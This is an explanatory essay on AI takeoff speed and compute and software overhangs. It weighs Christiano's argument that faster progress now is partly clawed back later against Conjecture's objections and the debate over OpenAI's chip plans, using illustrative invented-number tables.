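# Does faster AI progress slow the takeoff, and do public releases speed up competition?

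## Takeoff speed, overhang and the two claims

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI systems that can do a substantial share of human cognitive work to systems that can do all of it, and eventually more than people can. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and whether AI companies can lengthen it. One claim is that progress made now uses up easy gains, so that later progress is slower and people spend longer alongside AI that is useful but still limited. An opposing claim is that public releases of strong models attract investment and competitors, which speeds up the whole industry. OpenAI made a version of each claim in a single document in February 2023.

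### Timelines and takeoff speed

"Timelines" usually means how long it will be from today until AI reaches a stated level. Takeoff speed depends on how long the takeoff lasts once it has begun, so a slow takeoff is a long one. The two can combine in four ways. The invented dates below show what each combination would look like from late 2026.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Starts mid-2028, ends mid-2036 | Starts mid-2028, ends early 2029 |
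| Long timelines | Starts mid-2048, ends mid-2056 | Starts mid-2048, ends early 2049 |

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave an example of how people who agree on when takeoff starts can still disagree about its speed. In her example, AI in mid-2028 can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry. On the fast view, AI then improves AI so quickly that systems far beyond human ability exist within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, this loop speeds up only as machines also take over the physical work of making AI, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a period of years. Cotra's starting point is later than the table's, because the AI in her example can already do all of the scientists' intellectual work.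 She adds that anyone who expects a slow takeoff should probably expect a later start too, which makes "short and slow" a less natural pairing than the table suggests. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, illustrates "short and fast", with the steps from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence falling within months of each other.

The term "slow takeoff" is confusing. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the phrase, which its writer had long taken to refer to calendar time, while many people who used it meant smooth progress without jumps. Smooth progress can be very quick. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. One commenter on the criticism suggested naming a start and an end and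 saying how much time lies between them.

That remedy also gives the arithmetic behind much of the dispute. The length of a takeoff is its end date minus its start date, so it changes only if the two dates move by different amounts. Suppose faster research makes the slow takeoff, which runs from mid-2028 to mid-2036, start twelve months earlier. If it also ends twelve months earlier, it still lasts eight years. If it ends only four months earlier, it lasts eight months longer. If it ends two years earlier, it lasts one year less. The end comes earlier in all three cases, so even a longer takeoff can leave people with less time in total. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what people intend, has offered some arithmetic on the separate question of how far apart the two dates are likely to move.

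Christiano also proposed an economic test for a slow takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes it as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. From this he concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, objected that this comparison works only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. In his drawing, the slow curve starts to climb shortly before the fast one peaks, and it reaches the top later. They therefore disagree partly about whether to compare the curves by fixing the date when the climb starts or the date when superintelligence arrives.

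### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, offered a more direct measure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to when it could readily perform all of them as well as a human professional. He estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. AI at the time had an economic impact below $100 billion a year, and he doubted that it could readily automate even 1% of tasks.

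"Could readily" means that the measure covers what AI could do with modest changes to how people work, whether or not anyone has made those changes. Davidson calls growth in that ability the capabilities takeoff, and growth in AI's actual effect on the economy or some other part of the world the impact takeoff. If people can control the systems, he expects impact to lag behind capability. His rough guesses were three years for capability and ten for deployment. New technologies have typically taken decades to show up in growth figures, workers facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions to machines. He expects a much shorter lag within AI research, because regulation applies weakly there and the companies have a strong incentive to use their own tools. The research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, could therefore be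 well under way while the rest of the economy looks much as before.

Recent figures from OpenAI show how large the gap may be between AI that "helps with" work and AI that "can do" it. In September 2026, the company said that its AI agents had taken over much of the work of troubleshooting researchers' problems (Fortune, 2026). But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and researchers handed off very little high-level planning. Such systems are moderately capable, meaning that they are useful and have visible consequences but cannot yet replace human experts in every area.

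Davidson discusses weaknesses in using 20% as the starting point. Tasks within a job depend on one another, so automating 20% of a job is awkward without reorganising it, and AI that could do 20% might turn out to be close to AI that could do everything. But machines have taken over perhaps 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that could not come close to doing the rest. If AI reaches 20% this way, the takeoff by his measure could be long, and its beginning would feel like ordinary technical progress. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, and his takeoffs are longer when he measures from 20% to 100% of AI research instead.

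### Overhang

An overhang is an unused input that could raise AI capability quickly once somebody uses it. A compute overhang consists of unused computer chips, or unspent money that could buy them. A software overhang consists of better algorithms that nobody has yet found or applied.

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, described a compute overhang in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020). GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on capital projects, so they could already afford a language model at a hundred times the scale, for a billion dollars or more. Jones thought this required no new invention, only that executives stop treating language models as blue-sky research. He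 did think the supply of chips was a limit. GPT-3 accounted for about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several projects at a hundred times its scale could together have taken everything Nvidia made.

Jones was wrong to expect such projects to begin within months. Nine months later, no company had announced a training run near a hundred times the size of GPT-3's. The size of an overhang limits how far capability can jump but doesn't determine when it will. Money is also harder to convert into chips at the present scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that one phase of a single data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required nearly $10 billion, while the returns on spending on that scale remain deeply uncertain.

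Chess provides the software example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish 8, a modern program, played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. By matching the number of positions searched to the speed of old processors, it estimates that Stockfish would reach Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary desktop chip from 1994. It puts the gain from better algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress. The result is an estimate because the program was not run on a real 486 and was allowed more memory than such a machine would normally have had. It also relies on hindsight, since nobody had written the better program in 1994. As one reader observed,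 the experiment shows a gap in Deep Blue's day but doesn't prove that a similar gap exists now, in chess or anywhere else.

Writers use "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" loosely. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the phrase for a situation in which enough chips already exist to run many copies of powerful AI by the time someone writes the software for it. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that some friends gave several answers when asked what the term meant, and suggests that the best candidate is that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. The first definition is about running copies of a finished system and the second is about training a new one, so a developer that trains a bigger model today reduces the room for a sudden increase in training but may not change the number of copies that the world's chips could run.

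### The early-gains claim and the release claim

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the "safest quadrant" of the table above was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier. They also seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would leave more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and for society to adapt.

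Some readers could not see how the middle step worked. In the comments on Altman's essay, one objected that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to enlarge their training runs, so there would be a large compute overhang. Another supposed that Altman was instead making a comparison with a world that delays work on AGI for ten years while chips keep improving, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. On that reading, Altman's point is a good argument against stopping but gives weaker support for hurrying, because developers who keep working without hurrying also use new chips as they arrive.

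Alexander reconstructed a fuller version of the argument, about software, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). If researchers find the easy algorithmic improvements now, further progress will depend mainly on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. If they don't, an AI somewhat cleverer than people could find those improvements itself and become far cleverer before anyone noticed. In its strongest form, the early-gains claim is therefore that easy gains are limited, and that it is better to use them up while AI is weak than to leave them for a strong AI to use all at once. Using them up early shortens the time before the takeoff. Alexander, who was sceptical of the whole argument, called this "burning timeline".

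The release claim is about how other people respond to a strong model. A release may attract money, because investors and executives see customers paying for something they had thought was a research curiosity. Rivals may imitate the model, since they can test it and learn what is worth building. A company that has publicly fallen behind may also be tempted to cut short its own testing. Alexander thought this had already happened. By his account, other companies had comparable models within months of OpenAI's language and image models, and the research had "moved everyone forward together". In its strongest form, the claim is that a developer that releases a model sets the pace for its competitors as well as for itself, and cannot undo the effect by slowing down later.

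Altman's essay grants part of this, listing "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead OpenAI to change its plans for continuous deployment. By September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. In OpenAI's *An Alien Mind*, he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that the company would itself hold off on further scaling if it had to.

### Making, publishing, reporting and releasing

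Arguments about whether an AI company "sped things up" often run together four different acts.

| Act | What outsiders gain | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Making an advance, by finding a better method or training a stronger model | Nothing directly | Early gains |
| Publishing a method | A gain they can use without repeating the search | Early gains; release claim (imitation) |
| Reporting what a model can do | Evidence that the thing is possible and may pay | Release claim (money, haste) |
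| Releasing the model | Use of the model, and a product to compete with | Release claim (all three effects) |

In a public release, a developer makes a model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. In a restricted release, only selected users get access to the model or to its strongest functions. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, which doesn't require a release.

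The acts can come years apart and at different companies. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then used it to build GPT-3. Jones's forecast of hundredfold projects at Google and Facebook rested on GPT-3's reported abilities and estimated cost, both of which rivals could learn without using the model. Altman's critics in the comments blamed a release. One wrote that ChatGPT "did massively accelerate race dynamics". OpenAI had come to treat the acts separately. Altman wrote in a footnote that the company had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now aimed to safely share access to its systems and their benefits.

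The early-gains claim is about making advances, so a company could act on it without releasing anything. However, a secret advance uses up the gain only for the company that made it, and rivals that have not found it can still make the same gain later. Secrecy would also defeat much of the purpose, since the public cannot adapt to systems it has not encountered. Altman made a similar point in OpenAI's case for deployment, arguing that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. Alexander replied that this argument supports releasing a model, waiting until society and safety researchers have absorbed it, and only then releasing the next. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

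## How faster progress now could mean slower progress later

Altman did not say how much later progress would slow if researchers made the easy gains early. Christiano discussed this effect in 2023, while arguing about what researchers should publish. He had encouraged ARC Evals, which tested language models for dangerous abilities, to share more of its findings. Some people who worried about AI risk feared that such reports would draw investment into AI and show developers which weaknesses to fix. Christiano accepted that both could happen, but his "wild guess" was that the benefits of a better-informed public and industry were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. One of his reasons was that faster progress today would make some later progress slower.

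### Improving a neglected input

Christiano's main example was the language model agent, a program such as AutoGPT that has a language model work towards a goal one step at a time. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. Christiano considered a case in which they were investing only millions in agents, and good agents would make AI much more capable. Spending a little more on agents would then increase capability a lot, which is a software overhang.

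Investment in AI agents would probably come sooner or later, because more companies would start building them as the rewards rose. Those companies would begin with the cheapest improvements. If somebody makes those improvements today, AI is more capable today, but companies that start later have to spend their money on harder improvements that yield less. Capability then rises more slowly in those years than it otherwise would have. Some work takes a certain amount of time however much anyone spends on it, so the later slowdown may not cancel all of the early gain.

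The argument depends on other people making the same improvements later. If nobody else would have found them, the early gain is permanent. Christiano thought people usually do find them. His example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. By his account, several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and staff at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model.

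He applied the same reasoning, less confidently, to money. If AI companies buy every available chip, they can train bigger models next year. They must then wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to produce more chips before they can increase model size that much again, and the increase after that requires new factories.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, had already used a version of the argument to defend his own work at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Critics held that it made models more useful, and therefore more profitable, which sped up the development of dangerous ones. Christiano replied that without RLHF, people would underestimate the models for longer, and change would be more abrupt when they found out. Slower growth in spending now would also allow faster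 growth later, from a lower base. He thought it much better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He expected these effects to "claw back" most of the delay gained by avoiding RLHF.

### What a day of acceleration costs

For agents, Christiano guessed that one day of acceleration now would give back about half a day later. He was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day on which AI systems are very powerful is worth about two present days for technical work on safety, mainly because researchers would then have dangerous systems, or close relatives of them, to study. If *c* is the clawback, meaning the share of the lost time that comes back, and *v* is the worth of a later day measured in present days, then:

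net value of one day of acceleration = *c* × *v* − 1

The −1 is the present day lost. The table gives the result in present days for several values.

| | *c* = −0.5 | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | Break-even *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1 |
| *v* = 2 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| *v* = 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2.6 | 0.25 |
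| *v* = 10 | −6 | −1 | +1.5 | +4 | +8 | 0.1 |

Acceleration breaks even when *c* = 1/*v*. Christiano's central guesses meet this condition exactly, so a clawback of 0.4 would make acceleration harmful and one of 0.6 would make it beneficial. His range of 0 to 0.9 gives results from a loss of a full day to a gain of most of a day. He said he was ambivalent about speeding up agents but leaned towards thinking it good, mainly because he expected agents built from steps that people can follow to be safer than larger models. Even so, he strongly discouraged anyone from working on agents for the sake of safety, because commercial researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

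AI systems will probably do much of the world's thinking later on, which seems to make a later day worth even more. Christiano left this out of his estimate because the same AI labour would also speed up capability research, making lost time harder to recover, and he thinks the two effects cancel out.

The takeoff lengthens by the full time clawed back if the early gain comes before the takeoff starts and the slowdown comes during it. With a clawback of one half, a twelve-month advance makes the takeoff start twelve months earlier and end six months earlier, so it lasts six months longer. If part of the slowdown comes before the takeoff starts, the takeoff lengthens by less. If all of it does, the takeoff happens sooner but its length doesn't change.

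The number of days at stake also matters, and estimates differ widely. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had cut the time to powerful AI by a few days. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT had cut it by one to four weeks, while his critic Oliver Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. They roughly agreed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano thought a rise of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition. These are estimates of how much sooner powerful AI arrives overall, so they should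 already include any clawback. If later slowing claws back half of the initial acceleration, arriving four weeks sooner implies an initial acceleration of eight weeks.

### Why the average clawback is zero

Christiano added a caveat that severely limits the argument, which is that the clawback must average zero across all forms of progress. If every input to AI were a day further along, including chips, algorithms, money and the training of new researchers, AGI would arrive exactly one day sooner, and slower progress later would not win back any of the lost time.

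If one input has a positive clawback, another must therefore have a negative one. Suppose that software supplies half of present progress and has a clawback of 0.5. The other half must then have an average clawback of −0.5, so a day of acceleration from those inputs brings the end forward by a day and a half. Christiano expected areas with little investment to have positive clawbacks, because they can expand easily later, and areas with heavy investment to have negative ones. He thought that probably all software progress, and spending specific to machine learning, had a positive clawback. He put the clawback for more and better chips well below zero. That judgement matters a great deal for what AI companies should do, and others dispute it.

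In his account, a company that buys existing chips early runs into the limits of supply sooner, whereas a manufacturer that expands supply early removes a limit that would otherwise have slowed everyone down.

The caveat also means that "faster progress now, slower progress later" cannot be true of AI progress as a whole. Christiano sometimes put it almost that broadly, calling it "a really strong bet" in a discussion of the effect's size. But his reasoning was about a narrower case, in which some inputs to AI progress speed up while the rest stay roughly on schedule. He thought that if AI looked a year more advanced today, AGI might come only half a year sooner, because investment, chip improvements, staff training and product development also take time. More impressive AI would speed those up, but would save less than a year.

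### Conjecture's objection and the exponential curve

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, criticized this way of thinking. Conjecture argued that progress in a new field looks exponential until the current line of research runs out, so a small early gain increases all the progress that follows. In its graph, a small early increase made the first lethal AGI arrive years sooner. Conjecture added that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration as something others would soon have caused, the accelerations would add up.

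Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the "small" increase in the graph was enormous. It equalled a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe, which is to say, everything that the whole field would achieve in that time. He also objected to the appeal to compounding. On an exponential curve, the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level of capability, *C*:

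d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

Shah wrote that an advance on such a curve makes AGI arrive sooner by as long as the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress today, and that compounding does not increase this amount.

Suppose capability stands at 1 today and doubles every year, so that it reaches 16 in year 4 and 1,024 in year 10. An advance worth one year of progress raises it to 2 at once, so it reaches 16 in year 3 and 1,024 in year 9. The faster path is always one year ahead, although the gap in capability keeps growing. By year 9, the faster path is at 1,024 and the slower one is at 512.

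Conjecture's claim also fails on a hyperbolic curve, which climbs faster than an exponential, if the speed of progress depends only on current capability. One commenter wondered whether it might hold there, but an advance worth one year moves the field one year along the same curve, so every later milestone comes one year early, however steep the curve becomes.

This refutes the argument from Conjecture's graph, but it doesn't support Christiano's. If progress is purely exponential, the clawback is zero and the takeoff lasts just as long, so each day of acceleration loses a full day, however much later days are worth. A clawback requires the model to include something that would have happened later anyway. Suppose the same one-year advance comes from cheap improvements to agents, and other companies would have made half of those improvements in year 5. The field is then a year ahead until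 year 5 and only six months ahead afterwards.

In a third case, the early advance attracts enough extra money and talent to permanently raise the growth rate by a tenth. For each case, the table shows how many years from today capability takes to reach 16 and 1,024, first without the advance and then with it.

| | Reaches 16 | Reaches 1,024 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure exponential | 4.0 → 3.0 | 10.0 → 9.0 | 6.0 → 6.0 |
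| Others would have made half the gain in year 5 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 9.5 → 9.0 | 5.5 → 6.0 |
| The advance also raises growth by a tenth | 4.0 → 2.7 | 10.0 → 8.2 | 6.0 → 5.5 |

If the takeoff starts at 16 and ends at 1,024, the easy improvements lengthen it by six months and the extra growth shortens it by about as much. The dispute is about which case the world resembles, and the shape of the curve cannot show that.

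The arithmetic does not refute one of Conjecture's objections, which is that nobody can tell closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Conjecture claimed that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game, knew about chain-of-thought prompting a few years before the wider field did, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano answered that the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on the date of AGI. Ignorance of a simple method can delay progress by years if Conjecture is right, but only slightly if Christiano is.

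The commenter who raised the hyperbolic curve also gave conditions under which closing an overhang would be clearly good. It would have to be almost certain that others would eventually close it, and closing it early must not lead anyone to invest sooner or find further improvements. The overhang must also not be the only remaining obstacle to AGI. If it were, closing it would produce AGI at once, with no later period in which to recover any time.

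### Does early progress build momentum?

The last row of the table is the momentum objection. An impressive model attracts money, staff and customers, which lead to the next model sooner. Andrea Miotti, replying for Conjecture, gave the example of a discovery that brings $2 billion of extra investment into AI. If that money grows by 20% a year, the extra investment after ten years is far more than $2 billion, and more than if the discovery had come later.

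The sum is right: $2 billion becomes about $12.4 billion. But if total investment is also growing by 20% a year, the extra money keeps it ahead of schedule by the same amount of time. Suppose the total is $100 billion. An extra $2 billion puts it about 40 days ahead. Ten years later, the total is $632 billion instead of $619 billion, which is still about 40 days ahead. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same sum whether it came now or later. For early success to create momentum, it has to raise the growth rate itself, or bring in people and money that would never have come at all.

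Christiano knew of the objection and thought answering it was not entirely simple. It seemed to him that both theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI pointed "pretty strongly" towards slower progress later, and he had not seen anyone lay out the opposite case. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) later made part of that case, under the heading "Progress Begets Progress". It argued that a slowdown directly delays AI, while any rebound afterwards is a second-order effect, and that we should presume the direct effect is larger until someone has examined the details. That presumption is sensible for estimating when AGI will arrive, but it does less to settle whether acceleration is harmful. Even if slower progress later regains less time than acceleration first loses, the trade can still be worthwhile if later time is much more valuable.

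Later progress might offset a slowdown, just as it might offset a speedup. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes a leading company that stops enlarging its training runs for a while and then starts again. Its capabilities might resume growing at the old rate (a clawback of zero), or they might catch up completely with where they would have been (a clawback of one).

Evidence from other technologies gives some support to the lower figure. In the thread under Conjecture's post, a researcher at AI Impacts described unpublished work on the history of advances in AI and elsewhere. A lucky early advance makes no difference years later if each technology follows a trend that depends only on time, but it brings every later milestone closer if progress is an accumulation of separate advances. After a large advance, the proportional rate of progress seemed unchanged, which suggests that progress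 neither slows to cancel out the gain nor speeds up because of it. The researcher called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were also close to exponential, so they provided little evidence about fields that were running out of easy gains. The researcher's best guess still agreed with Christiano's.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases outside AI and answered "No". It was motivated by the concern that if AI progress were banned while chips kept improving, very rapid growth could follow when the ban ended. Its answer is therefore strongest as evidence against a large rebound after a pause, and weaker as evidence about cheap improvements that several companies are likely to find within a few years.

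### GPT-3 in 2010, GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano thought that whether faster AI progress was good or bad overall had changed over time. If researchers had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, he guessed that AI would have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018, only five years early. Half of the head start would already have gone. From there, progress would have been slower still, because the field would have used up the easy improvements and already been paying for bigger training runs. He believed the world would have been better off, with more time to respond to the danger and more good safety research.

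Christiano made the same argument about GPT-4. He thought the risk from AI would have been lower if humanity had trained it in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. Scaling up from there would have been prohibitively expensive, which would have made it easier to regulate. AI would already have been using a much larger fraction of the world's computing hardware, leaving less room to run extra copies. He thought a burst of AI-driven improvement might then have been several times slower. The world did become better prepared over the decade to 2022, but he did not think this made up for the difference.

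An early GPT-4 built with more money and labour on poor hardware is nearly the ideal case for clawback, because spending increases while chips don't improve. If better chips had produced the same model in 2012, Christiano's caveat suggests that slower progress later would have recovered much less of the time. A company could not have brought about either history by hurrying a little.

By 2023 he thought further acceleration was harmful in expectation, and he dated the change to roughly the time of GPT-3. Society had begun to invest much more in understanding and adapting to existing AI, so a day in 2023 was worth more than a day in 2012. The industry was also on course to scale up its systems 100,000-fold at a pace he found distressing. But he thought it fairly likely that he would later decide speeding up had been beneficial, because safety work in 2023 had mattered so little compared with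 work done closer to the danger.

Miotti agreed that faster progress had once been harmless but said this changed with GPT-2, or a similar event that made large language models the dominant approach. Conjecture also doubted that the world would have used the extra years well, because greater awareness of AI risk had in the past led some people to push capabilities harder. That would make later time less valuable, so more of it would have to be gained back to break even.

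*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Conjecture, proposed judging each acceleration by how much it leads society to adapt. Its example was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which it credited with making people take faked images more seriously at little risk. A reader pointed out that any plan to speed up first and slow down later works only if people know which level of capability is dangerous and can coordinate to stop before they reach it.

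## Which kinds of progress lengthen the takeoff

Speeding up every kind of progress at once would not lengthen the takeoff. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, showed this with two thought experiments. Suppose all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happened tonight. Extremely powerful AI would exist tomorrow, after a takeoff of one day. Now suppose instead that everyone on Earth fell asleep for twenty years, woke up and carried on from where they had left off. AI would arrive twenty years later, but the takeoff would be exactly as fast as before. (If it had already begun when people fell asleep, it would technically last twenty years longer, though nobody would be awake to use them.)

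In the comments on the journalist Garrison Lovely's early-2024 article *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, Logan Zoellner argued that any unused technology is a dangerous overhang, so pushing all of it forward makes the world safer. Byrnes replied that acceleration can slow the takeoff only if some bottleneck stands between today's AI and dangerous AGI, and only if the acceleration leaves that bottleneck alone. The best plan would then be to speed up everything else. He thought most people who expect AGI to come from familiar methods see the limited number of chips as all or much of the bottleneck. On that view, chip production is the last thing anyone should speed up. Zoellner conceded that he might have got carried away with his "everything overhang" idea.

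### Chips, factories, algorithms and agents

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of input matters. The world starts with 4 units of chips, and the stock doubles every year. AI companies use a quarter of the stock until the takeoff starts and all of it by the takeoff's end. The takeoff starts when AI uses 16 units and ends when it uses 1,024, so without acceleration the takeoff runs from year 4 to year 8.

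| What changes | Start (year) | End (year) | Length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies buy all existing chips from now on | 4 → 2 | 8 → 8 | 4 → 6 |
| New factories make the stock double every nine months | 4 → 3 | 8 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Someone doubles the efficiency of algorithms, and nobody else would have | 4 → 3 | 8 → 7 | 4 → 4 |
| Someone doubles it now, and others would have done so in year 6 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 7 | 3 → 4 |
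| Better agents halve the computing needed to reach the start | 4 → 3 | 8 → 8 | 4 → 5 |

Spending on existing chips mainly makes the takeoff start earlier. Companies reach moderately capable systems sooner, then run out of chips to buy and have to wait for the supply to grow. This kind of acceleration best fits Altman's 2023 argument, but it lengthens the takeoff only as long as chip manufacturers do not respond to the extra demand, and they have good reason to respond. AI Impacts notes that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. A few years of heavy buying therefore helps pay for the factories that make the takeoff end earlier too.

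New chip factories mainly bring forward the end of the takeoff. A commenter who worked on AI chips assumed a delay of about five years between an investment in manufacturing and the first new chips. With that delay, the factories in the example come too late to affect the start of the takeoff, but they bring the end forward from year 8 to year 7.25, which shortens the takeoff by nine months. If the takeoff is further away, new factories bring both dates forward, but they move the end by more because the extra growth has longer to accumulate.

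Better algorithms may or may not lengthen the takeoff. An improvement lets every chip do more work at both the start and the end of the takeoff, so a discovery that nobody else would have made shifts both dates equally. In the table, a discovery lengthens the takeoff only if others would have made it between the start and the end, which is another case of Christiano's clawback.

The effect is larger if AGI needs one missing insight that no amount of computing can replace. Suppose researchers find it in year 7. By then AI companies have far more chips than they need to start the takeoff, so it begins at once and ends a year later. If researchers find the insight in year 5, the takeoff still ends in year 8 but lasts three years. Byrnes worried about such a breakthrough. He wanted the world to have few chips flexible enough to run a new kind of algorithm when it came, which gave him another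 reason to oppose building more.

Algorithms and chips may also be less separate than the table suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress. Such a link is to be expected partly because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The model rules out a takeoff driven by software improvements alone. If the model is right, chips limit algorithmic progress as well as computing power, so a chip shortage strongly holds back the end of the takeoff. The shortage would have much less effect if AI could find large algorithmic improvements without more chips.

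Better use of existing models usually brings the start of the takeoff forward more than the end, which lengthens it. A good agent can make a model useful for work it previously couldn't do, but doing all human cognitive work probably takes a better model. Persuading more firms to adopt a tool changes neither date, because Davidson's measure counts what AI could readily do. Tools for AI researchers are an exception. A coding agent that speeds up the design of the next model also brings the end forward, and it could shorten the takeoff if it becomes more useful along the way.

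### Altman's chip plans

Lovely wrote *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* the day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise that much, but even 1% of it would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Less than a year earlier, Altman had defended short timelines partly because they would mean less of a compute overhang. Lovely found the two positions hard to reconcile, since cheaper computing speeds up AI without necessarily adding to anyone's understanding of it. One commenter on the article said more bluntly that nobody could credibly insist on pushing ahead for fear of an overhang while trying to raise investment in hardware by orders of magnitude.

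The commenter who worked on chips saw less of a contradiction. He imagined investors ignoring AI for twenty years while the price of computing keeps halving, until $7 trillion worth costs about $27 billion. Somebody then trains a huge model on chips that are already everywhere, and capability jumps. Under Altman's plan, each new chip would go straight into an AI cluster. Developers would see the results as they scaled up, and might find safety problems before they had enough hardware for something much more dangerous. The chips would also suit only certain kinds of model, so a radically different AI might not run on them.

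Byrnes objected that a thriving OpenAI with a chip programme should be compared with a thriving OpenAI without one, and that the programme leaves more chips in the world. The objection is sound. Specialised chips might be little use to an AI of a wholly new design, but a takeoff based on today's methods would need them.

Zoellner defended the plan differently, arguing that most of the chips would be built anyway. If so, the plan did little harm, but it still didn't reduce the overhang. Lovely had invited Altman to explain whether he had changed his mind, and later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Such deals mix two of the inputs in the table, because they use up chips that manufacturers can already make and encourage them to make more.

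### Is the overhang smaller if AGI comes soon?

Altman's critics had already objected that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to enlarge their training runs. In the toy example, AI companies use only a quarter of the world's chips when the takeoff starts, so they can quadruple their computing power as fast as they can buy the rest. The world's stock of chips takes two years to grow by the same factor.

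Short timelines therefore reduce the compute overhang only if AGI comes soon because companies have spent heavily on computing, which uses up much of their room to add more. If AGI comes soon because somebody has found a method that works with modest computing, everyone can scale it up afterwards and the takeoff may be quick. Altman did not distinguish these cases in his sentence.

Epoch AI argues that investors could in theory increase computing by several orders of magnitude. But this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain, so Epoch AI expects them to invest in stages, deploying products and checking the results before they spend more. Larger projects also take longer to complete. On this account, the overhang is large but companies can use it only gradually. An AI that could clearly do the work of experts would remove much of the doubt about returns, though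 companies would still have to build the data centres.

### The case against racing to use up hardware

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and rejects the whole idea of racing ahead to avoid an overhang. Its page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* describes the hope behind racing, which is that if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them, and people have time to adapt.

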